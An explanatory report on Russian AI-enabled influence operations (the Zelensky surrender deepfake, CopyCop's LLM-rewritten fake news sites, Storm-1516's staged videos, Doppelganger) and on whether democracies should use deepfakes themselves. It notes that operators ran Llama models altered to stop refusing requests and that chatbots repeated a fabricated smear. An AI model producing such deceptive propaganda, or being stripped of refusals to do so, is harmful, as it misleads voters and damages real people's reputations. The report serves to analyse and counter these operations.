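# Russia's AI-enabled influence operations and the debate over whether democracies should answer in kind

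## What Russia did: the Zelensky deepfake, CopyCop and Storm-1516

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, operators linked to Russia have used artificial intelligence to influence people in Ukraine, Europe and North America. They have filled hundreds of invented news sites with machine-rewritten articles and made videos in which fake witnesses accuse real politicians of crimes. Western officials and analysts now cite these operations in a debate over whether a democracy's military may use AI-made identities and faked video to influence people online. Answering in kind means using such tools against adversaries who use them. The opposing position, called the democratic line, is that democracies should refuse such deception whatever their adversaries do. Both camps cite Russia more often than any other country because its operations have targeted democratic publics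 for years and because companies, journalists and governments have published so much about how they work.

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift the beliefs or behaviour of a target audience, often with the sponsor hidden. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. An AI-generated persona is an invented online identity whose face, biography or posts come from AI. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that writes, translates and rewrites text on instruction. An influence operation needs none of these tools, and much of the Russian material consists of actors, forged invoices and paid reposts, so it helps to ask which parts of each operation used AI.

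### The surrender video of March 2022

On 16 March 2022, almost three weeks into the invasion, a video about a minute long began to circulate that seemed to show Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, surrendering at a lectern. In the translation in *Deepfake President Zelensky calls on Ukraine to surrender, as TV station hacked* (Cluley, 2022), the fake Zelensky says he has "decided to return Donbas", the eastern region Russia was fighting for. He says the army's efforts have failed and advises soldiers to lay down their arms and go back to their families.

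To support the video, hackers broke into the news ticker on Ukraine 24's live television broadcast and used it to urge Ukrainians to stop fighting. They also used it to claim that Zelensky had fled Kyiv, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022). The video itself appeared on a news website, which Michigan Public describes as the station's own and the Daily Dot reporter Mikael Thalen identifies as that of Segodnya, a Russian-language Ukrainian tabloid. Thalen's version fits the station's statement, which Snopes reproduced in *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack*. The statement names the "Today" website, and Segodnya is Russian for "today".

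In the deepfake, Zelensky's lips moved passably, but his accent was off, his face was pixelated, and his head was too big for his pale, motionless body. Reuters reported widespread ridicule of the video in *Deepfake footage purports to show Ukrainian president capitulating* (2022). Hetzner and Kahn (2022) pointed out in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams 'childish' viral deepfake* that breaking into a broadcaster and making a convincing deepfake take different skills, which might explain why the attackers managed only the first.

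Zelensky answered the same day, calling the video a "childish provocation". He posted a video of his own to say that Ukrainians were at home and defending their country, and told Russian soldiers that they were the ones who should lay down their arms. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the fake under its policy against misleading manipulated media and alerted other platforms. YouTube and Twitter also took it down, though Twitter let users share it to expose it. On VKontakte, a Russian social network that Kremlin allies control, other accounts amplified the hackers' messages by reposting them.

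Many Ukrainians already knew the video was fake. Almost two weeks earlier, on 2 and 3 March, Ukrainian agencies had warned them to expect it. Defence intelligence said that Russia might be preparing a video of Zelensky announcing surrender, possibly with his face in it, to spread panic and persuade troops to give up. Balachuk (2022), in *Intelligence*, quotes the agency's explanation of how such videos work and its joke that Ukrainians had already stocked up on popcorn for the Russian "masterpiece". The Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, asked people to imagine seeing and hearing Zelensky surrender on television and told them it would be false, as IMI reported in *Russia will use deep-fake about Ukraine's capitulation* (2022). People usually cite this case as an example of prebunking, which means warning an audience about a specific falsehood before it appears.

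The warning's effect is harder to judge. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness told Michigan Public that the early warnings and Zelensky's quick denial had helped slow the video's spread in the West. That is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, and the video might have failed anyway because the head did not fit the neck. Gregory also worried about the "liar's dividend", the idea that once people know convincing fakes exist, anyone can dismiss a real video as fake and leave others to prove it is real.

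No one has established who made the Zelensky deepfake. Ukraine 24 blamed "enemy hackers". Cluley doubted that a state was behind it, since a serious state effort would have produced something better. The message served Russia, and the Ukrainian warnings named Russia, but that isn't enough evidence to call the video a Russian state operation, as people on both sides of the dispute tend to do.

Such fakes later became common. In 2026 deepfakes of Ukrainian lawmakers urging surrender drew about 130,000 views, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. On 7 May 2026 a Facebook page called "Soldier's Truth" posted an AI-generated video of a man in uniform who said he had not been home in two years and asked whether his sacrifice was necessary. Euromaidan Press put the video's views at more than 915,000. Zelensky could deny his own surrender on camera within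 hours, but this soldier was invented, so there was no real person to come forward.

### CopyCop: rewritten news on invented sites

CopyCop began as a way to produce text in bulk and has little to do with deepfakes. The American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future named the network and described it in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). Its analysts found links between twelve web domains, most of them posing as local or national news outlets, with names such as the Miami Chronicle, the Boston Times and the London Crier. The operators copied articles from real news organisations, including Fox News, Al Jazeera and the Russian site Gazeta.ru. They had an LLM translate and slant the articles, then published the results as their own.

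An operator takes, for example, a report from the Paris newspaper La Croix or the French-language broadcaster TV5Monde and instructs an LLM to rewrite it from a conservative position, against the "liberal policies" of President Emmanuel Macron's government and in favour of working-class French citizens. The new version then appears on GB Geopolitics, a site that presents itself as British. Each site in the network seems to have uploaded new material automatically every 60 minutes, and Recorded Future inferred from this schedule that software handled at least part of the production and publishing.

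The analysts could reconstruct the path because the operators forgot to delete the instruction. It appeared in more than 90 articles published on GB Geopolitics, so it seems unlikely that anyone read them before publication. The operators also left in a note at the end of a Miami Chronicle article taken from Gazeta.ru that the summary was in a conservative tone, "as requested by the user". Another note listed the subjects to present favorably (Republicans, Donald Trump, Russia) and unfavorably (Democrats, Joe Biden, big corporations, the war in Ukraine).

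By March 2024 the network had published a total of over 19,000 articles, though some later summaries give that figure as a monthly rate.

Hardly any of this volume found readers on social media. The engagement that Recorded Future saw in the spring of 2024 centred on a much smaller number of stories that people had written for a purpose. One, on the Boston Times site, accused Zelensky's government of smuggling cocaine from Argentina. Another, on the London Crier site, claimed that he had bought Highgrove House, a former residence of King Charles, for £20 million. A single post about the Highgrove story drew over 250,000 views in a day. Russian embassy accounts spread it, as did accounts tied to Doppelganger, a separate Russian campaign that clones real news websites. Recorded Future nevertheless concluded that the operators had likely shown AI-generated disinformation to be viable at scale.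 Its observations support only the narrower claim that cheap text can be produced at scale.

Recorded Future's next report, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), supports this. Between 10 and 12 May 2024, within three days of the first exposure, the operators registered 120 new domains, most of them focused on the upcoming American election. They created more than 1,000 fake journalists for the sites, with AI-written biographies, and could publish a slanted version of someone else's article within 24 hours. But as of early June, the AI-written articles had received little or no amplification, except for those on one French-language site.

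The rewritten news serves mainly to make fabricated stories more believable, because a site with months of ordinary-looking articles is more convincing than an empty one. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Recorded Future describes sites that lie dormant, or keep posting AI-written articles, until the operators need one to carry a fabricated story. Of 35 new American-themed sites, only six had carried an original fabrication or appeared on social media by the time of the report. Over 300 sites appeared in 2025 up to September, including 94 aimed at Germany's federal election and at least 141 aimed at France, and the network added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili to its languages.

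The operators also changed their AI models. According to the first report, they had very likely used OpenAI's, but by 2025 they were probably running their own. These were based on Llama 3, which Meta lets anyone download, and other people had altered them so that they would no longer refuse requests. Recorded Future believes that John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who moved to Russia in 2016, runs the sites. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and that Western models had a Western bias.

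Running their own models made the operators less dependent on American companies but introduced new errors. One site published text giving the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Elsewhere, the operators published model output that described the source text as unclear and requested more context. Recorded Future's explanation is that removing a model's refusals can also damage its ability to follow instructions. Overall, the company saw only marginal improvement in the network's methods.

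### Storm-1516: the whistleblower who does not exist

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that spreads fabricated accusations through staged and AI-made videos. It overlaps so heavily with CopyCop that Recorded Future now treats the two as one network. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, separates them. It uses "CopyCop" for the websites and "Storm-1516" for the operation that plants stories on them, and it treats the sites as shared with other Russian operations. The distinction is useful because a count of websites and a count of false stories measure different things.

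A supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist usually starts a story by posting a video on a newly created channel, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. A fake news site then reports the accusation as news, and influencers pass it on, some for money and some out of sympathy, so readers encounter the claim far from its source. In VIGINUM's sample of 77 operations, 45 began on throwaway accounts and at least 18 began on CopyCop sites or accounts. About half also passed through real news outlets abroad, mostly in Africa and the Middle East, and several of those articles were labeled "sponsored". One South African outlet admitted that an intermediary had paid it about 620 euros for an article. The owner of an American-themed X account admitted taking $100 to post a video that supposedly showed Haitians voting illegally in the United States.

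The operators sometimes follow up on their own false stories. In August 2023 a man posing as an Egyptian journalist claimed that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a five-million-dollar villa on the Egyptian coast. That December a man posing as the journalist's brother accused Ukraine's intelligence services of murdering him over the story. Egyptian newspapers, which the operators had probably paid, ran the accusation, and Egypt's interior ministry had to deny it.

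Synthetic voices and faces have appeared in the videos since at least February 2024, allowing the makers to show a whistleblower's face where earlier films had hidden it. In October 2024 a probable deepfake used the likeness of a real former pupil to accuse Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of sexual abuse. Three audio clips of Barack Obama supposedly discussing the attempt on Donald Trump's life were also probably synthetic. But VIGINUM estimates that more than half of the 77 operations used recruited people to read a voice-over, play the witness or act out a scene. Fact-checkers identified one supposed Cartier employee, who said that Zelensky's wife had spent over a million dollars in the New York shop, as a student who had lived in St Petersburg. Other stories relied on ordinary forgeries, such as an invoice for a Bugatti that Zelensky's wife never bought.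 By 2026 AI had become a routine part of the video and audio work, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).

Storm-1516 put out stories twice as fast in the first quarter of 2026 as a year before, according to Bloomberg. VIGINUM counted 77 operations from August 2023 to early March 2025, 35 of them against Ukraine or its leaders. Bloomberg had counted more than 190 fabricated stories by April 2026, over 40 percent of them aimed at Ukraine and about a third at elections in other countries. Because VIGINUM counted operations and Bloomberg counted stories, the gap between their totals is a rougher guide to growth than Bloomberg's year-on-year comparison. By December 2025, Maitland and Lee (2025), of NewsGuard, were calling Storm-1516 the most prolific and fastest-growing of the Russian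 operations they follow.

In early 2026, several dozen items targeted Hungary's parliamentary election. Armenia, which has been moving away from Moscow and towards the West, has been a target for longer. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 campaigns against the country since the spring of 2025, with stories ranging from assassinations to marriage scandals. After Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan won re-election in June, the operators targeted an American-backed AI data centre about to open in the town of Hrazdan. They faked a TechCrunch video about an imminent earthquake and a Gizmodo video about power cuts. A supposed Iranian military message then named the site as a target, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia*. Other targets in 2026 included the Baltic states and candidates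 for the US Senate.

### Who pays for it

Technical evidence links the CopyCop sites to Dougan. The sites shared security certificates, a traffic-measuring tool and, in some cases, a server in Russia. Dougan has said he owns several of the domains but denies that they belong to a Russian influence operation. In May 2024 Recorded Future judged it very likely that someone was operating the network from Russia, but saw only a "realistic possibility" that the government directed or supported it. By September 2025 it thought it very likely that Dougan ran the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank.

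Two disclosures in late 2024 led to that change. In October the Washington Post, using documents supplied by a European intelligence service, reported that the GRU officer Yury Khoroshenky had funded and coordinated the work and that the GRU had helped Dougan obtain a server for generating text and deepfakes. In December the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the think tank and its director and said that the GRU had supported their operations. Ukrainian intelligence has since claimed, through Bloomberg, that GRU Unit 29155, which Western governments also link to sabotage and attempted killings, paid for the servers and the AI tools. Secondhand accounts differ on Khoroshenky's role. Meduza says he coordinates Storm-1516, while The Ukrainian Week says he handled coordination between Storm-1516 and a hacker group called Ember Bear.

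These claims agree on the main point, but nearly all of them come from governments or their intelligence services, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the evidence behind them. VIGINUM tried to check them and confirmed Dougan's role and his close ties to the think tank's director. It could not confirm that Khoroshenky, Unit 29155 or the think tank directly took part in running Storm-1516, and it calls Khoroshenky only a "potential officer" of the unit. It did find suggestive evidence. A 2022 conference programme lists a man with nearly the same name, beside Dougan, as the think tank's deputy director, and leaked personal records for a Yury Khoroshenky give the GRU's headquarters as his address.

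## Whether the operations worked: Doppelganger's leaked files and other evidence

Counting what these operations produced is much easier than finding out what they achieved. People who discuss their success use at least four measures, often without saying which one they mean. The first is output, the number of articles, videos and websites. The second is views, which covers how many people the material reaches and the clicks, reposts and searches that follow. The third is persuasion in a test, meaning how far survey respondents agree with propaganda after researchers show it to them. The fourth is a change in votes or policy. An operation can do well on one measure and fail on another, as CopyCop did when it published thousands of articles that hardly anyone shared.

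### Cloned newspapers and paid advertisements

Doppelganger offers the most detailed evidence, because files from one of its contractors leaked. Two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency (SDA) and Struktura, started the campaign in 2022. They copied the websites of news outlets such as Der Spiegel, Bild and the Washington Post, and used the names of real journalists. A copy's address might differ from the real one only in its ending. One planted story on the page slanted an event in Russia's favor, and the other links led to the real site.

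Few people would come across such a page on their own, so the contractors posted links in social media comments, partly through automated accounts, and bought advertisements on Facebook. Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025), in *Influence by Design*, compared the SDA's leaked drawings with the images in more than 6,000 Doppelganger ads and found 76 of its cartoons in 360 of the ads. In November 2023, while Germany was discussing more military aid for Ukraine, SDA artists drew German taxpayers throwing money into a grave with "Ukrainian Army" on the cross. German Facebook users saw the cartoon three days later. On 9 October 2023, two days after the Hamas-led attack on Israel, ads in France and Germany accused Ukraine of selling weapons to terrorists and reached more than 237,000 accounts.

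In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's web domains and published an FBI affidavit that described the SDA as working under the Russian government's direction and control. The department also stressed the campaign's use of AI in its press release. The leaked files suggest that AI played a smaller role. On the podcast *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, said he had found only one instruction about AI in them. It is a June 2023 note about using ChatGPT to make memes in the style of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky, as well as cartoons. Rid assumes that the company also used AI for some of its text, though this is hard to prove for a short comment. But the comment logs he read look like the work of people, who made mistakes and took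 varying amounts of time to save a screenshot after each post. Doppelganger is therefore weak evidence about AI.

The European Union sanctioned the SDA in July 2023 and the United States followed in March 2024, but the company kept buying ads. It is uncertain how many people clicked on them. Bouchaud and colleagues had 480 screenshots from the SDA's advertising accounts, which recorded 15.2 million impressions and about 74,000 clicks between May and July 2022. For the roughly 8,000 ads they found from August 2023 to October 2024, Meta's public library gave the reach but not the clicks, so they assumed that people still clicked at the average 2022 rate of 0.57 percent. In their summary they estimate more than 123,000 clicks in the EU after the sanctions, but in the body of the report they estimate about 192,000, without explaining the difference.

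Both numbers depend on the old click rate and leave out ads the researchers never detected. They also exclude people who saw a cartoon without clicking, which matters because by June 2024 the SDA's staff were discussing using images without links to get past Meta's checks. Still, even the higher figure is small for more than a year of advertising in France, Germany, Italy and Poland, which together have about 250 million people, and a click shows only that someone opened a page.

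DomainTools, a company that sells data about internet domains, used a different method and reached a much higher estimate of 1.5 to 2.7 million users exposed in a typical Doppelganger wave. It inferred this from the subscriber counts of the channels involved and from past campaign activity. A subscriber count is an upper limit on a channel's regular audience, and many subscribers will never see a given post.

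### What the SDA told its clients

In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the SDA's files to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the Estonian outlet Delfi. The company had just over 100 staff, of whom 20 to 25 monitored foreign media. It dealt directly with Russia's presidential administration and, like any contractor, had to show results to its client.

The SDA's best results were the negative press coverage it received. One spreadsheet lists 163 press reports about its work. A promotional video it made for the presidential administration mentions its exposure, and the name Doppelganger, in the first sentence. In some reports, staff boasted about their exposure before giving any figures for what they had done. Bouchaud and colleagues describe another document in which staff reviewed nine months of posts by one fact-checking organisation in each of four countries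 and counted how many concerned SDA material. Treating each debunking as a sign of success, they concluded that the campaign was succeeding in France and Germany and recommended more work on Italy and Spain.

Rid concluded that the SDA exaggerated its success to the Kremlin. It sometimes claimed, without good evidence, that the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene had amplified its material. He found its internal reporting so shallow that he would not accept the company's claim of credit as proof that it had done anything. The SDA also mostly picked up themes that Americans and Europeans were already arguing about, so its contribution was hard to separate from everyone else's.

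Rid thinks Doppelganger had a real effect for the work of a 100-person company, but mainly because Western journalists and officials were so afraid of it and kept talking about it. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a 2025 report by Pamment and Tsurtsumia for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, similarly found that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact. It also found that countermeasures had not worked as intended and that the SDA had exploited them to strengthen its position.

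Rid and the Swedish researchers worked from the same leak, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The files are very good evidence of what the SDA told its client, but they reveal little about what German readers thought of its cartoons. They do give a strong reason to distrust the SDA's own claims of success and any Western estimate that relies on those claims.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

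DC Weekly, a fake American news site, provides something close to an experiment on how AI affects output. It came before CopyCop's invented city newspapers and worked in the same way. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. On 20 September, they began using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to rewrite the articles. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared the two periods.

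After the switch, daily output was 2.4 times as high. The site had slowed down in the two months before, which would have exaggerated the AI's effect, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more people. The operators also used AI to choose what to publish. It gave one Fox News article about alleged abuses at the US tax authority a score of 75 for importance, and its explanation of the score appeared in the published text.

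The operators also drew on a wider range of material. Copying had limited them to outlets that already had the right slant, whereas a language model could translate Russian state media or make a mainstream article more cynical. To measure breadth, the researchers sorted the text into 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy, which rises as an article spreads more evenly over several topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that a typical article mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site as a whole covered more of them. Coverage of guns and crime also rose, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

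Finally, they showed 880 Americans articles from before and after the switch and found that the AI-assisted ones were no less persuasive. This fits an earlier paper, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-3 could write propaganda that Americans agreed with and, with some human editing, could match the foreign originals.

This does not show that DC Weekly changed anyone's mind. Researchers showed the respondents the articles, whereas most Americans never visited the site. The study also compared two kinds of propaganda, so "no loss" means that the AI-written version did about as well as the copied one. The operators probably didn't need these articles to persuade anybody, since the articles, like CopyCop's, served mainly as cover for invented stories.

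### The yachts

One of those invented stories reached the US Congress. In November 2023 an obscure YouTube channel posted a video claiming that associates of Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million with stolen Western aid. DC Weekly published the accusation as news. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, and Greene linked to it on X, calling aid to Ukraine "the most corrupt money scheme of any foreign war in our country's history". Meduza reports that JD Vance, then a senator and now vice-president, brought up the yachts when explaining why he opposed more aid. The yachts' brokers denied any such sale.

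In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) call this process narrative laundering because it hides where a story came from, much as money laundering hides the origin of cash.

Other stories like the one about the yachts also succeeded. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) studied 11 Storm-1516 stories from July 2023 to December 2024 claiming that Zelensky or his wife had bought something extravagant. The stories were easy to track because they contained words that hardly anyone had used about the couple before, such as "Bugatti" and "Cartier". For each story, the researchers calculated the share of X posts mentioning Zelensky or his wife that also contained its keywords, and compared each week after its release with the four weeks before. They did the same with Google searches. They also had a language model classify 40,000 posts to see whether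 talk of corruption in general increased.

| Share of posts or searches about Zelensky | Before the story | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X with the story's keywords | under 0.1% | about 7.5% | about 1% |
| Posts on X implying corruption | about 10% | about 17% | back to about 10% |
| Google searches with the story's keywords | about 0.1% | over 5% | about 2.5% |

These are large effects for fabricated stories, and the searches suggest that real people, not only bots, were paying attention. The keyword result is hard to explain without the stories, because people had little reason to mention Zelensky and a Bugatti together until someone made up the purchase. It also counts against Rid's 2024 claim that the yacht theme did not seem to have come from Russia. The corruption result is less certain, since it assumes that no unrelated corruption news broke in the same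 weeks. That effect was also brief, and averaged over the full 18 months, the 11 stories raised the share of posts about corruption by roughly one percentage point.

Fact-checkers dealt with nearly all of these stories, often quickly, but the fact-checks hardly affected the conversation. Posts supporting the idea that Zelensky was corrupt outnumbered posts debunking it by more than 27 to 1.

Warren and colleagues did not try to measure whether any of this changed opinions. They note that earlier studies of Russian operations looked for changes in attitudes or voting and found none. They object that those studies compared people who had seen Russian posts with people who had not, and so missed everyone who heard the same story from a friend or a politician. They add that an operation may not need to change beliefs to work. Linvill argues in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade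 to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) that if a story dominates the conversation, politicians may conclude that their voters believe it and act accordingly.

That could well happen, but nobody has shown that it did. Greene and Vance opposed aid to Ukraine long before they heard the yacht story. It gave them a vivid example, but there is no sign that it changed their position. Congress approved another large aid package in April 2024. The case shows that a Russian fabrication can enter the debate over a real decision, which is more than most propaganda achieves, but not that it affected the outcome.

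### Armenia's election

In *Noise Without Effect*, published by the research company CheckFirst, Marinier and Châtelet (2026) examined the campaign against Armenian Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan before the parliamentary election of 7 June 2026. They downloaded everything they could from 56 Storm-1516 sites aimed at Armenians. Between 22 April and 22 May, they also used ten keywords in French, English and Russian to check what TikTok, YouTube and Bluesky recommended to logged-out users in Paris.

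The 56 sites had published 37,370 articles since November 2025, of which 94.9 percent were duplicates. One piece about the Armenian clergy appeared 837 times. The operators had evidently set up a language model to rewrite articles from real Armenian outlets and then left it running unsupervised. When the model returned a message that a text could not be rewritten because it wasn't a journalistic article, nine sites published that message a total of 109 times. Another 208 articles reported that some users couldn't open a genuine news site, apparently because the software had copied an error notice as though it were news.

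A little of the material did spread. GlobalHye, an Armenian diaspora group based in the United States, reposted a video that bore the hallmarks of Storm-1516 and accused Pashinyan of selling Armenian television to a Turkish company. On TikTok, most videos about him were hostile and many of the top accounts used AI-generated video, but much of this content came from Armenians abroad and from Azerbaijan, with no known link to Moscow. The AI videos did not necessarily get more views than the others.

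Pashinyan's victory is the only evidence for the "without effect" in the title, and it is weak evidence. He was already the favourite in the polls, and without the campaign he might have won by more, or by the same margin. Marinier and Châtelet did not survey voters or count how many Armenians visited the 56 sites. Their platform tests show what an outsider in Paris would see, and none of their keywords was in Armenian. They did establish that tens of thousands of articles can contain very little original material. Storm-1516 also targeted Hungary in 2026, and the defeat there of Viktor Orbán, the EU prime minister on the best terms with Moscow, likewise does not show that the campaign had no effect.

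### What AI has changed so far

There is now little doubt that AI has changed how influence operations produce material. Case studies in *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report by the analysis company Graphika, show campaigns producing material faster and in larger amounts, rather than becoming more sophisticated as researchers had expected. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) thinks that AI can raise quality as well as quantity. One of her examples is a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, who used Anthropic's Claude to churn out articles. But she considers it an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion, and the evidence from Doppelganger, DC Weekly and Armenia does not settle it.

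Influence operations may also be reaching people through AI chatbots, which view counts don't measure. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated some of its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate and gets a false answer may never know the video exists. Nobody has published a count of the voters who received such answers.

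Much of what outsiders know about these operations comes from companies that sell protection against them. Alethea's *AI Risk Management Platform Uncovers Russian Influence Operation* describes Storm-1516's "high-impact" stories and also advertises the company's detection software. Rid jokes that people can make money in Washington, Brussels and Moscow by exaggerating what disinformation does, and he suspects that Washington pays best. This is no reason to dismiss the companies' work. Recorded Future also sells threat intelligence, yet it reported that hardly anyone was sharing CopyCop's articles. But while other researchers can check a list of fake domains, they usually can't check a company's estimate of how many people a campaign reached or how much it mattered.

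## The argument for answering in kind

People who want democracies to answer in kind argue that adversaries already use these tools at low cost, that debunking arrives late and does little harm to the makers of a fake, and that a democracy that abstains leaves foreign audiences to its enemies. They add that deceiving an enemy in war is old and often lawful, and that a well-placed fake order might save lives. They can make this case without showing that Russia has swung an election. However, these arguments come from different people, several of whom reject the conclusion that democracies should run Russian-style covert propaganda.

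### What the US military has asked for

The American military has come close to stating the position officially in its requests to industry. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which leads the military's elite units, publishes a list of technologies it wants companies to build, and in October 2022 it added a section on influencing foreign audiences. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023), SOCOM wanted better ways to conduct "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns", including a new generation of deepfake videos. It also wanted to take over people's internet-connected devices to learn which messages they would accept.

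In 2024 the Joint Special Operations Command, part of SOCOM, asked for AI-generated personas. Each had to look like a unique person who does not exist, with photographs good enough for an identity document and selfie videos that social media algorithms could not detect as fake. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) reported that their stated use was to "gather information from public online forums". Such personas deceive the people they meet, but persuading those people was not part of the stated use.

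SOCOM's 2025 list was more ambitious. Biddle (2025) reported in *Pentagon Document* that the command wanted "agentic" AI, meaning systems that act with little human instruction, to expand its influence operations, influence foreign audiences and "suppress dissenting arguments". SOCOM reasoned that the internet moves too fast for service members to keep up, whereas a program could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". SOCOM spokesman Dan Lessard replied that humans would oversee any such system and that these operations do not target the American public.

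A Pentagon request of September 2026 sounds similar but is closer to camouflage than to propaganda. The department wants AI "personalities" for decoy mobile phones, according to *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated 'personalities' for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026). Phones constantly reveal their location and identity, and an enemy's AI can search that data for patterns. The decoys would imitate real users to confuse that AI.

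All four are requests. They show what the military wanted companies to offer, not that it bought anything, and even a purchase would not show that anyone had used the product. SOCOM hoped to buy the items on its 2025 list over the next five to seven years. The military is known to have used simpler tools. In 2022 Meta and Twitter removed fake accounts run by US Central Command, some with AI-generated profile pictures.

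Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads SOCOM, has also warned about adversaries' tools, as Tucker (2026) reported in August in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. That danger is a good reason to verify and protect information, but a much weaker reason to make American deepfakes, which could add to the confusion.

### The steps of the argument

There is good evidence that the tools are cheap. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, estimated that someone with a reasonable background in machine learning could produce deepfake videos at scale with public code and perhaps $10,000 of hardware. Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Below the Threshold* (2026) argues that adversaries operating short of open war are moving faster than the doctrine that governs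 American operations.

In *Replicating Reality*, a College of William & Mary paper, Hogan (2020) argues that a country that refuses to build deepfake weapons will also fall behind in defence. Detection tools quickly become outdated. One company's detector was almost perfect on a set of deepfakes released by Google, but missed 40 percent of those found on the internet. Hogan concludes that the United States should develop the weapon even if it never uses it. Her own evidence weakens this argument, however. She describes a Pentagon research programme that already made convincing deepfakes to train detectors, so defenders can evidently make them without preparing to deceive anyone.

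Supporters can cite Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, on the limits of debunking. In the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare*, he writes that removing a deepfake is unlikely to change what people believe and may draw more attention to it. Criminal penalties don't deter much either when the offender's own government is behind the fake. The Russian operations fit this description, since fact-checks hardly affected the talk about Zelensky's supposed purchases and the SDA reported debunkings to its client as successes. But Nasu does not conclude that democracies should make their own fakes. He points instead to Washington's early release of intelligence about Russia's plans before the 2022 invasion, which he thinks arguably worked.

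The legal part of the argument is strong for wartime. The law of armed conflict permits ruses, such as decoys and bogus orders that appear to come from the enemy's own command. It forbids perfidy, which is winning an enemy's trust by falsely claiming legal protection and then betraying that trust, for example by luring soldiers into an ambush with a fake invitation to meet the Red Cross. Nasu considers a deepfake lawful in war unless it is perfidious or is mainly a threat of violence meant to terrorise civilians and causes the kinds of harm the law covers. Commanders must also take constant care to spare civilians. He notes that in May 2021 the Israeli military reportedly spread false news of an advance into Gaza to lure Hamas fighters into tunnels that it then attacked.

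Outside war, the main legal limit is the ban on coercive interference in another country's affairs. Most propaganda probably isn't coercive enough to break it, but peacetime deception may still be unwise.

John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that the United States "must not forgo the opportunity" to develop deepfakes for armed conflict, where they might make one commander appear to be in several places at once. But he thinks the damage to American credibility outweighs any benefit in competition short of war, where he wants the military to tell the truth. Hogan also recommends using deepfakes only in combat, although her list of possible uses includes threatening to destabilise a rival government.

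The most sympathetic example is a fake military order. Byman and colleagues imagine a deepfake of a Russian general telling his troops to withdraw from a besieged Ukrainian city so that humanitarian aid can get in. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024), in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, suggest a fake order that stops soldiers from invading a defenceless country. If either worked, it might save many lives. But they expect the strategic effect of such an order to be limited, and an adversary might respond by invading sooner or purging its officers. Soldiers who have learned to suspect fakes may also ignore genuine orders, including orders to cease fire, a risk the Brookings report describes in general terms.

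### Where Russia comes into it

These sources differ in how they use the Russian record.

| Source | What it supports | Reference to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| SOCOM's 2025 list, in Biddle | AI agents for influence abroad | None in the stated reason, which is the speed of the internet |
| Decoy phone request, in Peck | AI imitation of phone users | "Adversaries" |
| Small Wars Journal, July 2026 | Faster American operations short of war | "Adversaries", with Ukraine and Iran as the wars where the tools appeared |
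| Hogan | Deepfakes in combat only | Russia's 2008 campaign against Georgia, before these AI operations |
| Tramazzo, for the Modern War Institute | Deepfakes in armed conflict only | The Zelensky video and a site with AI-generated Ukrainian bloggers, by name |
| Byman and colleagues, for Brookings | Rare, targeted use after review | The Zelensky video, by name |
| Byman and colleagues, in Lawfare | A presumption against use, with exceptions | Deepfakes of Zelensky and senior Ukrainian defence officials |

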